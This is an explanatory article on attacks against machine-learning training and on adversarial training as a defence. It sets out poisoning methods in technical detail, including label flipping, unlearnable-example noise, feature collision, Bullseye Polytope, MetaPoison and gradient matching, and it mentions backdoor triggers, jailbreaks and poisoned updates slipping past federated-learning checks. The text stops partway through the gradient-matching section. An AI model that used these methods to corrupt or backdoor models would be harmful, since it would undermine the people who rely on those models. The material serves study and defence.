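# Attacks on the training of machine-learning models, and adversarial training as a defence

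## What counts as an attack on training, and what is adversarial training?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer works out from examples. In an attack on training, someone deliberately alters the examples, or the procedure that turns them into parameters, so that the finished model fails in a way the attacker wants. Adversarial training, despite the name, is a defence. The defender alters the training examples to make them as hard as possible for the model, keeps the correct answer attached to each, and trains on the result, so that small malicious changes to an input will fool the model less often. Researchers developed the method against attackers who tamper with the finished model's inputs rather than its training, and later tried it against corrupted training data.

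### Training, and when an attacker can act

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several categories. It is trained on inputs paired with their correct labels, such as images and the names of what they show. A loss function gives each of the model's answers a number that is high when the answer is badly wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write the loss as L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts, x for the input and y for its correct label. The aim of training is to find the θ with the lowest expected loss over the whole population of possible examples. Nobody has the whole population, so the trainer minimises the average loss over a finite collection of examples.

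A model's parameters depend on its training examples, so anyone who can change some of the examples has some influence over the parameters. A training-time attack uses this influence. Training only reduces the average loss, so a model can do very well overall and still give absurd answers to inputs chosen to cause them. A test-time attack looks for such inputs by altering existing ones, and leaves the trained model unchanged. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

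Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) draw the same line between a training stage and a deployment stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They use "poisoning" for all attacks in the training stage, where an attacker might control part of the data, the labels, the parameters or the code of the learning algorithm, and "evasion" for test-time attacks that change a prediction.

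An attack that comes after a system's release can still be an attack on its training, if the system keeps learning from the inputs people send it. Vassilev and colleagues describe several cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, all of this kind. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from conversations on Twitter in 2016, was taken offline within 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter. Someone also submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, and the service began to misclassify that family.

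### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

Judging a defence requires knowing which attacker it has to stop. Security researchers describe that attacker in a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, insist on a threat model because a claim of robustness without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the stored parameters, or change a picture so much that it shows something else.

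Some attackers want the model to give any wrong answer, while others want a particular one. In malware detection, the defender may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but hardly at all about harmless programs that raise an alarm.

The possible attacks depend on what the attacker can access. An attacker may be able to change the training data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it later receives, or may only be able to send queries and read the answers. For poisoning, it also matters whether the attacker controls the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classifiers that learn from files submitted to a shared platform. Attackers can submit files, but antivirus signatures or another outside process supplies the labels. An attack that works under this restriction is called a clean-label attack. Every altered example still carries its correct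 label, so checking the labels will not expose the attack.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including, in Vassilev and colleagues' definition, its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works, and gray-box attacks fall in between. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists a no-box case, in which the attacker has neither knowledge nor direct access. White-box knowledge is a strong assumption, but researchers test under it because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of how well a defence holds up. Keeping a model secret gives only limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model, prepare the attack on it, and then use that attack against the target. This works for both adversarial examples and poisoned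 training data.

### The four classes in NIST's taxonomy

For classifiers and other predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues sort training-time attacks into four classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | What fails | Must anyone add something to the input later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training examples or their labels | Accuracy in general | No |
| Targeted poisoning | Training examples, usually without control of the labels | The prediction on one input, or a few, that the attacker has chosen | No |
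| Backdoor poisoning | Training examples, some of which now contain a trigger | Predictions on inputs that contain the trigger | Yes, the trigger |
| Model poisoning | The model's parameters, or the updates that go into them | Any of the above | Only if the attacker planted a backdoor |

The classes overlap. "Availability", "targeted" and "backdoor" describe kinds of failure, whereas "model poisoning" describes a point of entry, and an attacker who can tamper with the parameters directly can cause any of the three failures. Only backdoors depend on later inputs. An availability or targeted attacker has nothing left to do once training is over, but a backdoor stays dormant until an input contains its trigger (a small patch in the corner of a photograph, for instance), so a model that has one can pass ordinary tests.

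Other papers classify these attacks differently. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recognise the same three goals, but they separately classify attacks by what the attacker alters (labels, inputs or both) and distinguish tampering with a model's parameters from data poisoning. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) group poisoning with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to disregard its safety rules, because both use data to subvert a model. This grouping is reasonable for a survey of how risks pass between data and models, but it is less helpful for judging adversarial training, since poisoning changes the model's parameters and a jailbreak does not.

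### How large a change, and how to score the damage

Researchers usually cap the attacker's alterations with a single number, the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). In the standard case, the input is an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the budget is 8, or 8/255 as a fraction of the scale. The attacker may raise or lower every pixel value by at most 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All the pixels may change at once, some up and others down. This rule, called an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit, caps the largest single change and sets no separate limit on the total. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences, fixes ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the field's common test set of small photographs in ten classes.

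The budget has to be small enough that the correct label stays correct. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the scale can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly. Even with a suitably small budget, the rule is a crude model of real attackers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, where attackers had simply cropped, masked or blurred images. Carlini and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that a model that cannot resist small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, even though resisting them does not guarantee that it will withstand other attacks.

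Poisoning attacks also have budgets, which limit both how much the attacker can change each training image and how many images they can change. The defender chooses a defence budget, which is the largest change to train against. This need not equal the attack budget, and a result holds only for the pair of budgets that produced it.

Three scores recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, in the strict sense used by Croce and colleagues, is the share that the model classifies correctly under every alteration the budget allows. Computing it exactly is generally intractable, so testers run actual attacks and measure a third score, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This score can overstate robust accuracy but not understate it, because a better attack might cause more errors.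 For example, one network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the budget fixed at 8, its accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

Croce and colleagues make scores comparable by running AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks in which each attack tries only the images that the previous ones failed to break. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for a range of robust models on CIFAR-10 at the same budget. Their clean accuracy is between 82% and 94%, but their robust accuracy is between 27% and 64%, so even the most robust model fails on more than a third of the images under attack.

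Neither accuracy measures whether a targeted poisoning succeeded, because a model can classify every test input correctly, altered or not, and still be wrong about the one input the attacker cares about. Targeted attacks and backdoors are therefore measured by the poison success rate. In each trial, the experimenter poisons a dataset, trains a model on it and checks whether the model makes the attacker's chosen prediction. Seven successes in ten trials give a rate of 70%. Availability attacks can be measured by the fall in clean accuracy, since that is the damage they do.

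### Adversarial training in outline

Adversarial training changes one step of ordinary training. For each example in a batch, the trainer searches within the defence budget for the alteration that raises the model's loss the most, keeping the label the same. The trainer then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered examples. Formally, this is a min-max problem. The search has to start afresh for each new batch because the model has changed. This takes a lot of computation, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered examples. Mądry and colleagues found that the same architecture reached 87.3% on such examples after adversarial training, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

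Both the poisoner and the defender train a model on altered examples. The poisoner alters them to teach the model something false, while the defender wants the model to learn to answer correctly despite the alterations.

Adversarial training aims to make a model stable around genuine examples. If the loss stays low for every permitted alteration of an input, then no permitted alteration of that input can fool the model. This reasoning assumes that the training examples and their labels are honest. If an attacker has poisoned some of them, the defender searches for hard versions of poisoned examples, and the argument no longer establishes what the model will learn. The defender's alterations might drown out a faint pattern that the attacker hid in the images, or they might make the model learn it more firmly. Robust accuracy can't show which happens, because it measures only performance on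 altered test inputs. Finding out requires poisoning a dataset, training on it adversarially and measuring the resulting clean accuracy or poison success rate.

Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion. They do not list it among their defences against poisoning, which include filtering the training data, combining the votes of several models and discounting examples with unusually high loss. The omission is weak evidence that adversarial training fails against poisoning, but it suggests that the method's record against evasion has not settled whether it works there.

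### Why the tester must know the defence

Ordinary testing is a weak check on any defence. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attacker does not sample at random, so a defence has to be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and with the aim of defeating it.

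The assumption that the attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system, but must assume that the method itself is public. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), any convincing threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can send queries.

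Existing attacks, however strong, are no substitute for an attack designed against the defence being tested. Their designers tuned them against earlier defences, and they can fail against a new one for reasons that have little to do with security. The best-known example is gradient masking. Many attacks use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest. A defence that scrambles the gradient stops these attacks but may leave all the adversarial examples in place. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can recover the direction by querying the model or using a different loss function.

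Researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in one study and thirteen published defences in another, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Croce and colleagues note that several defences fell to new adaptive attacks even though their inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which suggests that people are not very good at finding weaknesses in their own defences.

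The same standard applies to training-time attacks. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server, which may try to exclude updates that look malicious. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers can get past such checks by adding constraints to the calculation that produces the malicious update. In a fair test of adversarial training on poisoned data, the poisoner would know the defence budget and the training procedure in advance and could design the poison to survive both.

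## How can altered training data make a model inaccurate?

In an availability attack, the victim trains the model as usual and gets parameters that fit the training data well. But the attacker has chosen that data so that the model performs badly on all other data.

### The attack as a two-level problem

Write δᵢ for the change that the attacker makes to training input xᵢ, and θ*(δ) for the parameters that the victim gets by training on the altered inputs. In the formulation that Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, use, the attacker faces one optimisation problem with another inside it:

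- Outer problem: choose δ, within the attack budget, to maximise the average of L(θ*(δ), x, y) over clean examples (x, y).
- Inner problem: θ*(δ) is the θ that minimises the sum of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the training set.

An attacker who adds examples or changes labels chooses those instead of δ, but the structure is the same.

The inner problem makes this computationally demanding. A poisoner can score a candidate only by training a model on it, whereas someone looking for an adversarial example works with a finished model, so θ stays fixed and scoring is quick. Using gradients doesn't avoid the computation, because the attacker has to know how a slight change to one training image would alter the parameters thousands of updates later. Calculating that requires tracing back through the entire training run, and each calculation yields only one small improvement to the poison. Fowl and colleagues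 call the exact problem intractable for neural networks, the many-layered models that dominate image recognition. It can be manageable for simpler models.

### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number. Inputs in class −1 are normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1, and inputs in class +1 with mean +1 and variance 1. The training set has 100 points from each class, and for simplicity we assume their averages are exactly −1 and +1. The classifier assigns a new point to the class with the nearer average, so the boundary is at 0. A point is misclassified if it lies more than one standard deviation from its class mean towards the other class, which happens about 15.9% of the time.

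Now the attacker adds ten points at −20, all labelled +1.

1. The points in class +1 used to sum to 100. They now sum to 100 − 200 = −100, and there are 110 of them, so their average is about −0.91.
2. The average of class −1 is still −1, so the boundary moves to the midpoint of −1 and −0.91, or about −0.95.
3. About 48.2% of class −1 lies above the new boundary, and the classifier gets all of it wrong. Only about 2.5% of class +1 lies below.
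4. If the classes are equally common, the overall error is the average of those two figures, about 25.4%.

Ten points out of 210 have raised the error by more than half. An eleventh would raise it to about 73%, because it would move the average of class +1 down to −1.08, past the average of class −1. The classifier would then assign most points to the wrong class.

The attack is also easy to catch. Nearly all genuine points lie between −4 and +4, so a filter that discards anything more than 4 units from the median of its class would remove all ten poisoned points and almost nothing else. Ten points at −3 would pass this filter, but they raise the error only from 15.9% to 16.3%. Researchers have proposed similar filters for real classifiers. *Curie* (2016), for example, describes one that tries to remove an attacker's points before the system retrains. An attacker who expects a filter therefore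 needs examples that look ordinary but still raise the error substantially.

### Flipping labels

The crudest attack gives some of the training inputs wrong labels without changing the inputs themselves. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how this affects the accuracy of three standard classifiers, none of them a neural network. They trained each one on 8,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 8,000 from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They first gave a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the images a random wrong label.

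Mislabelling 20% of the digits reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from about 90% to 83%, and that of a linear support vector machine from 84% to 79%. The accuracy of a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. The results on clothing were similar, although the support vector machine lost slightly more accuracy with 10% of the images mislabelled than with 20%. This difference is probably noise, since each figure comes from one random seed and 2,000 test images.

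These losses are small for so much corruption, probably because random flips are divided among many wrong labels. With ten classes and 20% of labels flipped, each wrong label gets only about 2% of a class's images, and the correct label keeps 80%. An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an attack by Xiao and Eckert on support vector machines that searches for the flips that cause the most errors. Khan and Abusaqer did not try any optimised attack, so their figures show what an attacker can achieve without choosing the flips carefully.

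They also planted backdoors at the same three rates. The trigger worked on at least 96.7% of the test images that carried it, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

### One well-chosen point

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how much more damage an attacker can do by optimising where the added training points go. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Only the training points on the edge of the margin, or on the wrong side of that edge, affect where the boundary goes. A new point in the right place can therefore move the boundary a long way.

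The attacker adds one point, x_c, with a fixed label, to the training data and positions it to make the trained SVM's loss on a separate validation set as high as possible. The search starts from a copy of a genuine example with its label flipped. At each step the attacker retrains the SVM, calculates which direction of movement for x_c would raise the validation loss fastest, and moves it slightly that way. The search ends when the loss has almost stopped rising.

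This is the same two-level problem, but its inner part is tractable. When one training point moves slightly, the optimal SVM solution changes smoothly, as long as the same points stay on the edge of the margin. Biggio and colleagues could therefore derive a formula for the effect of each move. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, but noted that the attacker could instead use a substitute dataset from the same source.

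Tests of the attack used pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with 100 training images for each pair. In the example runs, adding a single image raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. Each search started from an image with a flipped label, so the runs also show that the optimised image did far more harm than a random flip. However, one added image has an unusually large effect when there are so few training images, and results varied a lot over repeated runs.

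The experiment also had the outlier problem. For a linear SVM, the validation loss can keep growing as the attack point x_c moves further from the real data, so Biggio and colleagues had to stop the search once x_c was too far away. Without such a limit, the best attack would resemble the ten points at −20.

### Small changes to correctly labelled images

Someone who looked through the data could spot an outlier or a 7 labelled as a 1. Later attacks on neural networks are harder to spot because they leave the labels alone ("clean-label" attacks) and change each pixel only slightly, usually by at most 8/255 of its range. But the attacker normally has to alter the entire training set.

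*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) tackles the two-level problem directly. It trains a second neural network, a noise generator, which takes a training image and outputs the change to make to it. In each round, a stand-in classifier first trains on the noisy images while the program records every step. The program then goes back over those steps and works out, for each one, how different noise would have changed the classifier's loss on clean images after one further update. It adjusts the generator to increase that loss. The program looks only one update ahead because the calculation over the whole training run is impossible.

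On CIFAR-10, the noise cut a small network's test accuracy from 77.3% to 28.8%. On MNIST, it cut accuracy from 99.3% to 0.25% when it could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness scale, but accuracy fell steeply only once that limit exceeded 15%. The same noise also damaged other kinds of classifiers, including random forests and SVMs, so the attacker didn't need to know which model the victim would use. Feng and colleagues could also choose which errors the model made. When they tried to make it read each digit as the next one up, it did so 79.7% of the time.

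In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) dropped the outer problem. They chose noise that makes the training loss as small as possible, minimising L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over both θ and δ. The program trains a model for a few steps, adjusts the noise on each image to lower the loss further, and repeats until the model makes hardly any errors on the noisy images. The idea is that once the noise has brought an image's loss close to zero, the gradient from that image is also close to zero, so training on it barely changes the parameters. A ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, reached 94.8% test accuracy after training on clean CIFAR-10 images and 19.9% after training on images with this noise.

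Fowl and colleagues instead made the loss as large as possible for a fixed model. They trained a network on clean data, froze it, and used 250 gradient steps to turn every training image into an adversarial example against it. A new network trained on those images, still with their correct labels, scored 6.25% on clean CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 94.56% for a network trained on the original images. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack worked best when it pushed every image of a class towards one particular wrong class. Accuracy then fell from 66.6% to 1.5%, and it still fell to 3.6% when the allowed change to each image was halved.

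Huang and colleagues had also tried loss-increasing noise, but it did not prevent learning when each image got its own noise. They used 20 gradient steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also allowed for the random crops and flips that victims apply in training. These changes probably explain much of the difference in results.

Fowl and colleagues compared several attacks on the same network, with the same limit of 8/255 on the size of the changes. Accuracy was 90.5% with random noise, 31.1% with Feng and colleagues' generator, 19.9% with Huang and colleagues' noise, and 6.25% with Fowl and colleagues' own adversarial examples. The size of the changes therefore explains very little of the damage.

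### Why such small changes work

The leading explanation is that the noise provides a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent from clean images. If the model can lower its loss by relying on the noise, training does little to make it learn the harder patterns that distinguish a cat from a dog. Feng and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave their trained CIFAR-10 classifier only the noise generated for unseen test images, without the images themselves. The classifier predicted the correct class 73% of the time.

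Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested the idea in two ways. They first checked whether a linear model, one of the simplest classifiers, could predict the labels from the noise used in several published attacks. It got 100% of the training labels right for the noise of Feng and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, and at least 91.5% for adversarial examples. On the clean images, it got only 49.9% right.

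This could have been a side effect, so they built a shortcut from scratch. They drew random numbers that clustered around a different point for each class, spread each number over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, reduced the intensity until the pattern was barely visible and added it to the images. This noise depended only on the images' labels and took under three seconds to generate for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for the optimised attacks. It reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.5%, which is strong evidence that an easy shortcut is enough to ruin training.

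Non-linear shortcuts can also work. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, examined noise in which a fixed rule determines each pixel from its neighbours. A linear model predicted only 39.6% of the labels from this noise, fewer than from clean images, yet networks trained on the noisy data reached only 13.8% accuracy. A small two-layer network can separate the noise by class, so the shortcut explanation still holds if shortcuts need only be simple, not linear.

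Shortcuts also can't fully explain why training on adversarial examples makes a model inaccurate. Clean test images don't contain the shortcut, so a model that had learned nothing else should score about 10% on CIFAR-10, the same as chance. Fowl and colleagues' result was lower, at 6.25%, so something must be steering the model towards wrong answers. They argue that the noise carries real features of the wrong class. If the attacker alters dog photographs until the frozen model classifies them as cats, the victim's model learns to associate those cat features with the label "dog", and later labels clean photographs of cats as dogs. Their networks did confuse the same pairs of classes that the attack had used. When they relabelled each poisoned image with the class the frozen model assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.7%, which would be hard to explain if the noise were an arbitrary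 code.

### When only part of the data is altered

All these attacks lose most of their effect when the training set includes a fair number of clean images. Yu and colleagues compared training on a mix of clean and altered CIFAR-10 images with training on the clean images alone. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

| Share of training images altered | Clean part only | With Huang and colleagues' noise | With adversarial examples | With synthetic shortcuts |
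|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | – | 19.9 | 6.3 | 13.5 |
| 90% | 82.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| 80% | 86.5 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 86.3 |
| 50% | 92.4 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| 20% | 93.9 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

Raising the share of altered training images from 90% to 100% lowers accuracy from about 85% to below 20%. When even a tenth of the images are clean, the model can't fit them all using the shortcut and has to learn what the objects look like. This kind of attack therefore fails as sabotage unless the attacker controls nearly all the data. But the model learns very little from the altered images beyond what it learns from the clean ones, which matters to someone who only wants their own images to be useless for training.

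If the attacker instead alters every training image of one class, the model can fail on that class alone. When Yu and colleagues added their synthetic noise to all the training images of one CIFAR-10 class, the model recognised only 2.7% of clean test images from that class but 94.7% of those from the other classes. Every training example of the class carried the shortcut, so the model could classify them without learning the class's real appearance.

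### Protecting images from scraping

Most research on small-change attacks presents them as a form of protection. Companies collect photographs from the web and train on them without permission, and a person who adds slight noise to a picture before posting it might make it useless for training. In this case the poisoner is the owner of the images, and the victim is the company that scrapes them. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers work that already extends to text, audio and three-dimensional scans, and describes how researchers keep developing new protections and new ways to remove them.

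Huang and colleagues tested their noise on face recognition by altering all the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. The model then identified clean photographs of those 50 only 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everybody else. Fowl and colleagues lowered accuracy on the protected people to 8% with adversarial examples. The protection was much weaker against face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The model had learned to compare faces from photographs of the thousands of unprotected people, and it could apply that skill to the protected ones.

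Several studies have found ways to undo the protection. The simplest, from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, exploits the shortcut's simplicity. They fit a linear classifier to the pixels of the protected images, which gives one pattern of weights per class. When every image in a class carries the same added noise, these patterns closely resemble that noise. They then subtract from each image its components along those patterns and train a network on the result. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the learned patterns, each image x becomes (I − QQᵀ)x.

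This method raised accuracy from 14.5% to 90.0% against the class-wide form of Huang and colleagues' noise, but only from 24.6% to 65.2% when each image had its own noise. It hardly helped against Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples, raising accuracy from 8.0% to 14.7%.

A model can learn something useful from protected images even if its accuracy is low. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on protected data, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. With Fowl and colleagues' poison, accuracy reached 70.0%, compared with 36.0% for a network whose frozen layers had never been trained. This is unimpressive as a practical attack, since Yu and colleagues got 82.6% by training an ordinary network on only the same number of clean images. But it shows that the poisoned network had learned useful information about the images, which the owners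 presumably wanted to prevent.

In *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on clean test images rose along with training accuracy for the first three epochs (passes through the data). Training accuracy then rose sharply while test accuracy collapsed, as the model came to depend on the protective noise. Their countermeasure detects the sudden, tidy clustering by class that accompanies this change, then returns to an earlier version of the model and slows the learning of its first layers. They report that it defeats all the leading protections they tested. Adversarial training can also recover much of the lost accuracy, although *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise designed to withstand such training.

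A company that scrapes photographs has an advantage over the people trying to protect them, because it can keep a photograph it fails to learn from today and try again later. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a photograph can't be changed once other people have copies of it, so its protection has to withstand every method invented later.

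## How can poisoned data change one prediction or plant a hidden trigger?

Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave accuracy on clean data almost unchanged, and the attacker often needs to alter 1% of the training set or less. Availability attacks, by contrast, can be detected by measuring the model's accuracy, and the versions that make only small changes fail unless the attacker controls nearly all the training data.

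The better choice between a backdoor and targeted poisoning depends on who controls the inputs. A backdoor can work on inputs that the attacker has never seen, but someone has to add the trigger to them. Targeted poisoning works on only one chosen input, the target, which nobody has to alter. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't add a trigger to those emails, but can add to the filter's training data by sending emails to people whose mail the filter learns from.

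### The attacker's problem and three ways to train

An attacker who controlled the labels could usually carry out targeted poisoning by adding a copy of the target with the wrong label, because the model would memorise it. The attacks below have to work with clean labels. To get a particular photograph of a bird, x_t, classified as a dog, the attacker typically makes small changes to photographs of dogs, which keep the label "dog". The two-level problem differs from the one for availability attacks only in its outer part. The attacker now chooses δ, within the attack budget, to minimise L(θ*(δ), x_t, y_adv), where y_adv is the label the attacker wants and θ*(δ) are again the parameters the victim gets by training on the altered data.

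How hard the attack is depends on how the victim trains the model. The early layers of an image classifier, called the feature extractor, turn an image into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer separates the classes with a linear boundary in the space of features. A victim who trains from scratch starts with random parameters and adjusts all of them. Fine-tuning starts with an already trained network and adjusts all its layers on new data. The option that needs the least computation is to freeze a trained network's feature extractor and retrain only the last layer.

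### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues attack the frozen case by making a training image whose features match the target's. Let f(x) be the features of image x, and let b be an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the target to fall into. The poison p is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to b, so that people still give it b's label, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that reduces the distance in features and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back towards b.

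Suppose b is a dog and the target is a fish. The poison looks like a dog, so it is labelled "dog", but its features place it among the fish. Retraining the last layer moves the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the target ends up there too because it lies right beside the poison.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, by retraining its last layer to tell dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poison among 1,801 training images (0.06%), and the attack succeeded in all of them. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. But the task was unusually favourable to the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every training label, including the poison's.

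When researchers fine-tuned every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poisoned image failed to change the target's classification. The early layers changed so that the poison's features looked like those of its own class again, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each of 50 different images before optimising them. No small adjustment to the early layers could then separate all 50 from the target, so the target moved with them into the wrong class. These 50 poisons, 0.1% of the training set, made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

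Each poison is in effect an adversarial example with its correct label, which is what adversarial training adds to the training data. Shafahi and colleagues note that training on the poisons makes the network harder to fool with altered dog images that imitate the target. As a side effect, the network misclassifies the target itself.

### Surrounding the target

Feature collision depends on knowing the victim's feature extractor, because two images whose features match in one network may be far apart in another. An attack called Convex Polytope addresses this by placing several poisons around the target in feature space. A linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label must also give that label to every point between them. This is because the score of any weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, is the same weighted average of their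 scores. If the score w·f(p_j) + a is positive for each poison p_j, the average's score is positive too.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in this method. The optimisation has no reason to continue once the target is just inside the region between the poisons, and a slightly different feature extractor can leave it outside. Their attack gives k poisons equal weights and minimises

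‖f(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j f(p_j)‖² / ‖f(x_t)‖²,

summed over several substitute networks that the attacker has trained. This puts the target near the centre. Fixing the weights also saves a slow calculation, and cut the time for a full attack on the last layer from 1,002 minutes to 47.

Five poisons in a retraining set of 500 images (1%) succeeded 42.5% of the time, and ten succeeded 57.75%. Those tests allowed each pixel to change by up to 10% of its range, about three times the usual 8/255. With a limit of 3%, five poisons succeeded 33% of the time. The attack also depended on data that a real attacker might not have. The success rate was only 20–25% when the substitute networks and the victim's feature extractor shared no training images.

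A physical target won't look exactly the same in every photograph. To allow for this, Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's features with their average across five photographs of the same car from different angles. The poisons then worked on 49.6% of photographs from other angles, over 16 percentage points more than with a single photograph, without using more poisons.

### Looking ahead through training

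A victim who trains from scratch has no feature extractor for the attacker to study in advance. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, therefore go back to the two-level problem and approximate its inner part by looking two training steps ahead:

1. Take a partly trained network with parameters θ₀ and train it for one step on data that includes the poisons, to get θ₁.
2. Train it for another step to get θ₂.
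3. Calculate how a change to each poison would have altered L(θ₂, x_t, y_adv), and adjust the poisons to lower it.

Poisons made on one network worked only for that network at that stage of its training. The attack therefore averages over 24 networks at different stages. It trains each network a little further after every adjustment to the poisons, and restarts a network from random parameters when its training ends. This is meant to make the poisons push any network toward the attacker's goal at any stage of training.

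When the victim fine-tuned an existing network, MetaPoison reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisoned images among 50,000 training images (0.05%). With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded in 40–90% of trials against networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. Feature collision scored 0% in the same test. However, the from-scratch attack could slightly shift the colours of the whole image as well as change each pixel by up to 8/255, so it was allowed larger changes than usual.

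Huang, Geiping and colleagues also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing how. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time. The success rate was much lower than in their own tests, but they did not know the service's network or training settings.

### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) avoids simulating training. The attacker can't add the target to the training set with the wrong label, but can alter other images so that their gradients point the same way as the mislabelled target's would. Because a network learns by following gradients, training on these images pushes its parameters towards the wrong answer for the target.

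Define two gradients with respect to the parameters θ:

- g_adv is the gradient of L(θ, x_t, y_adv), the loss on the target with the attacker's label.
- g_poison is the sum of the gradients of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the altered images, with their correct labels.

The attacker takes a network trained on clean data, keeps θ fixed, and chooses δ within the budget to minimise

B(δ) = 1 − ⟨g_adv, g_poison⟩ / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖).

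The brackets ⟨ , ⟩ stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

To see why this works, consider one training step of size α. If g is the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, the step changes θ to θ − αg. For a small step, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

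−α⟨g_adv, g⟩.

If the inner product is positive, a step the victim takes only to reduce the training loss also reduces the attacker's loss, moving the model closer to the attacker's goal.

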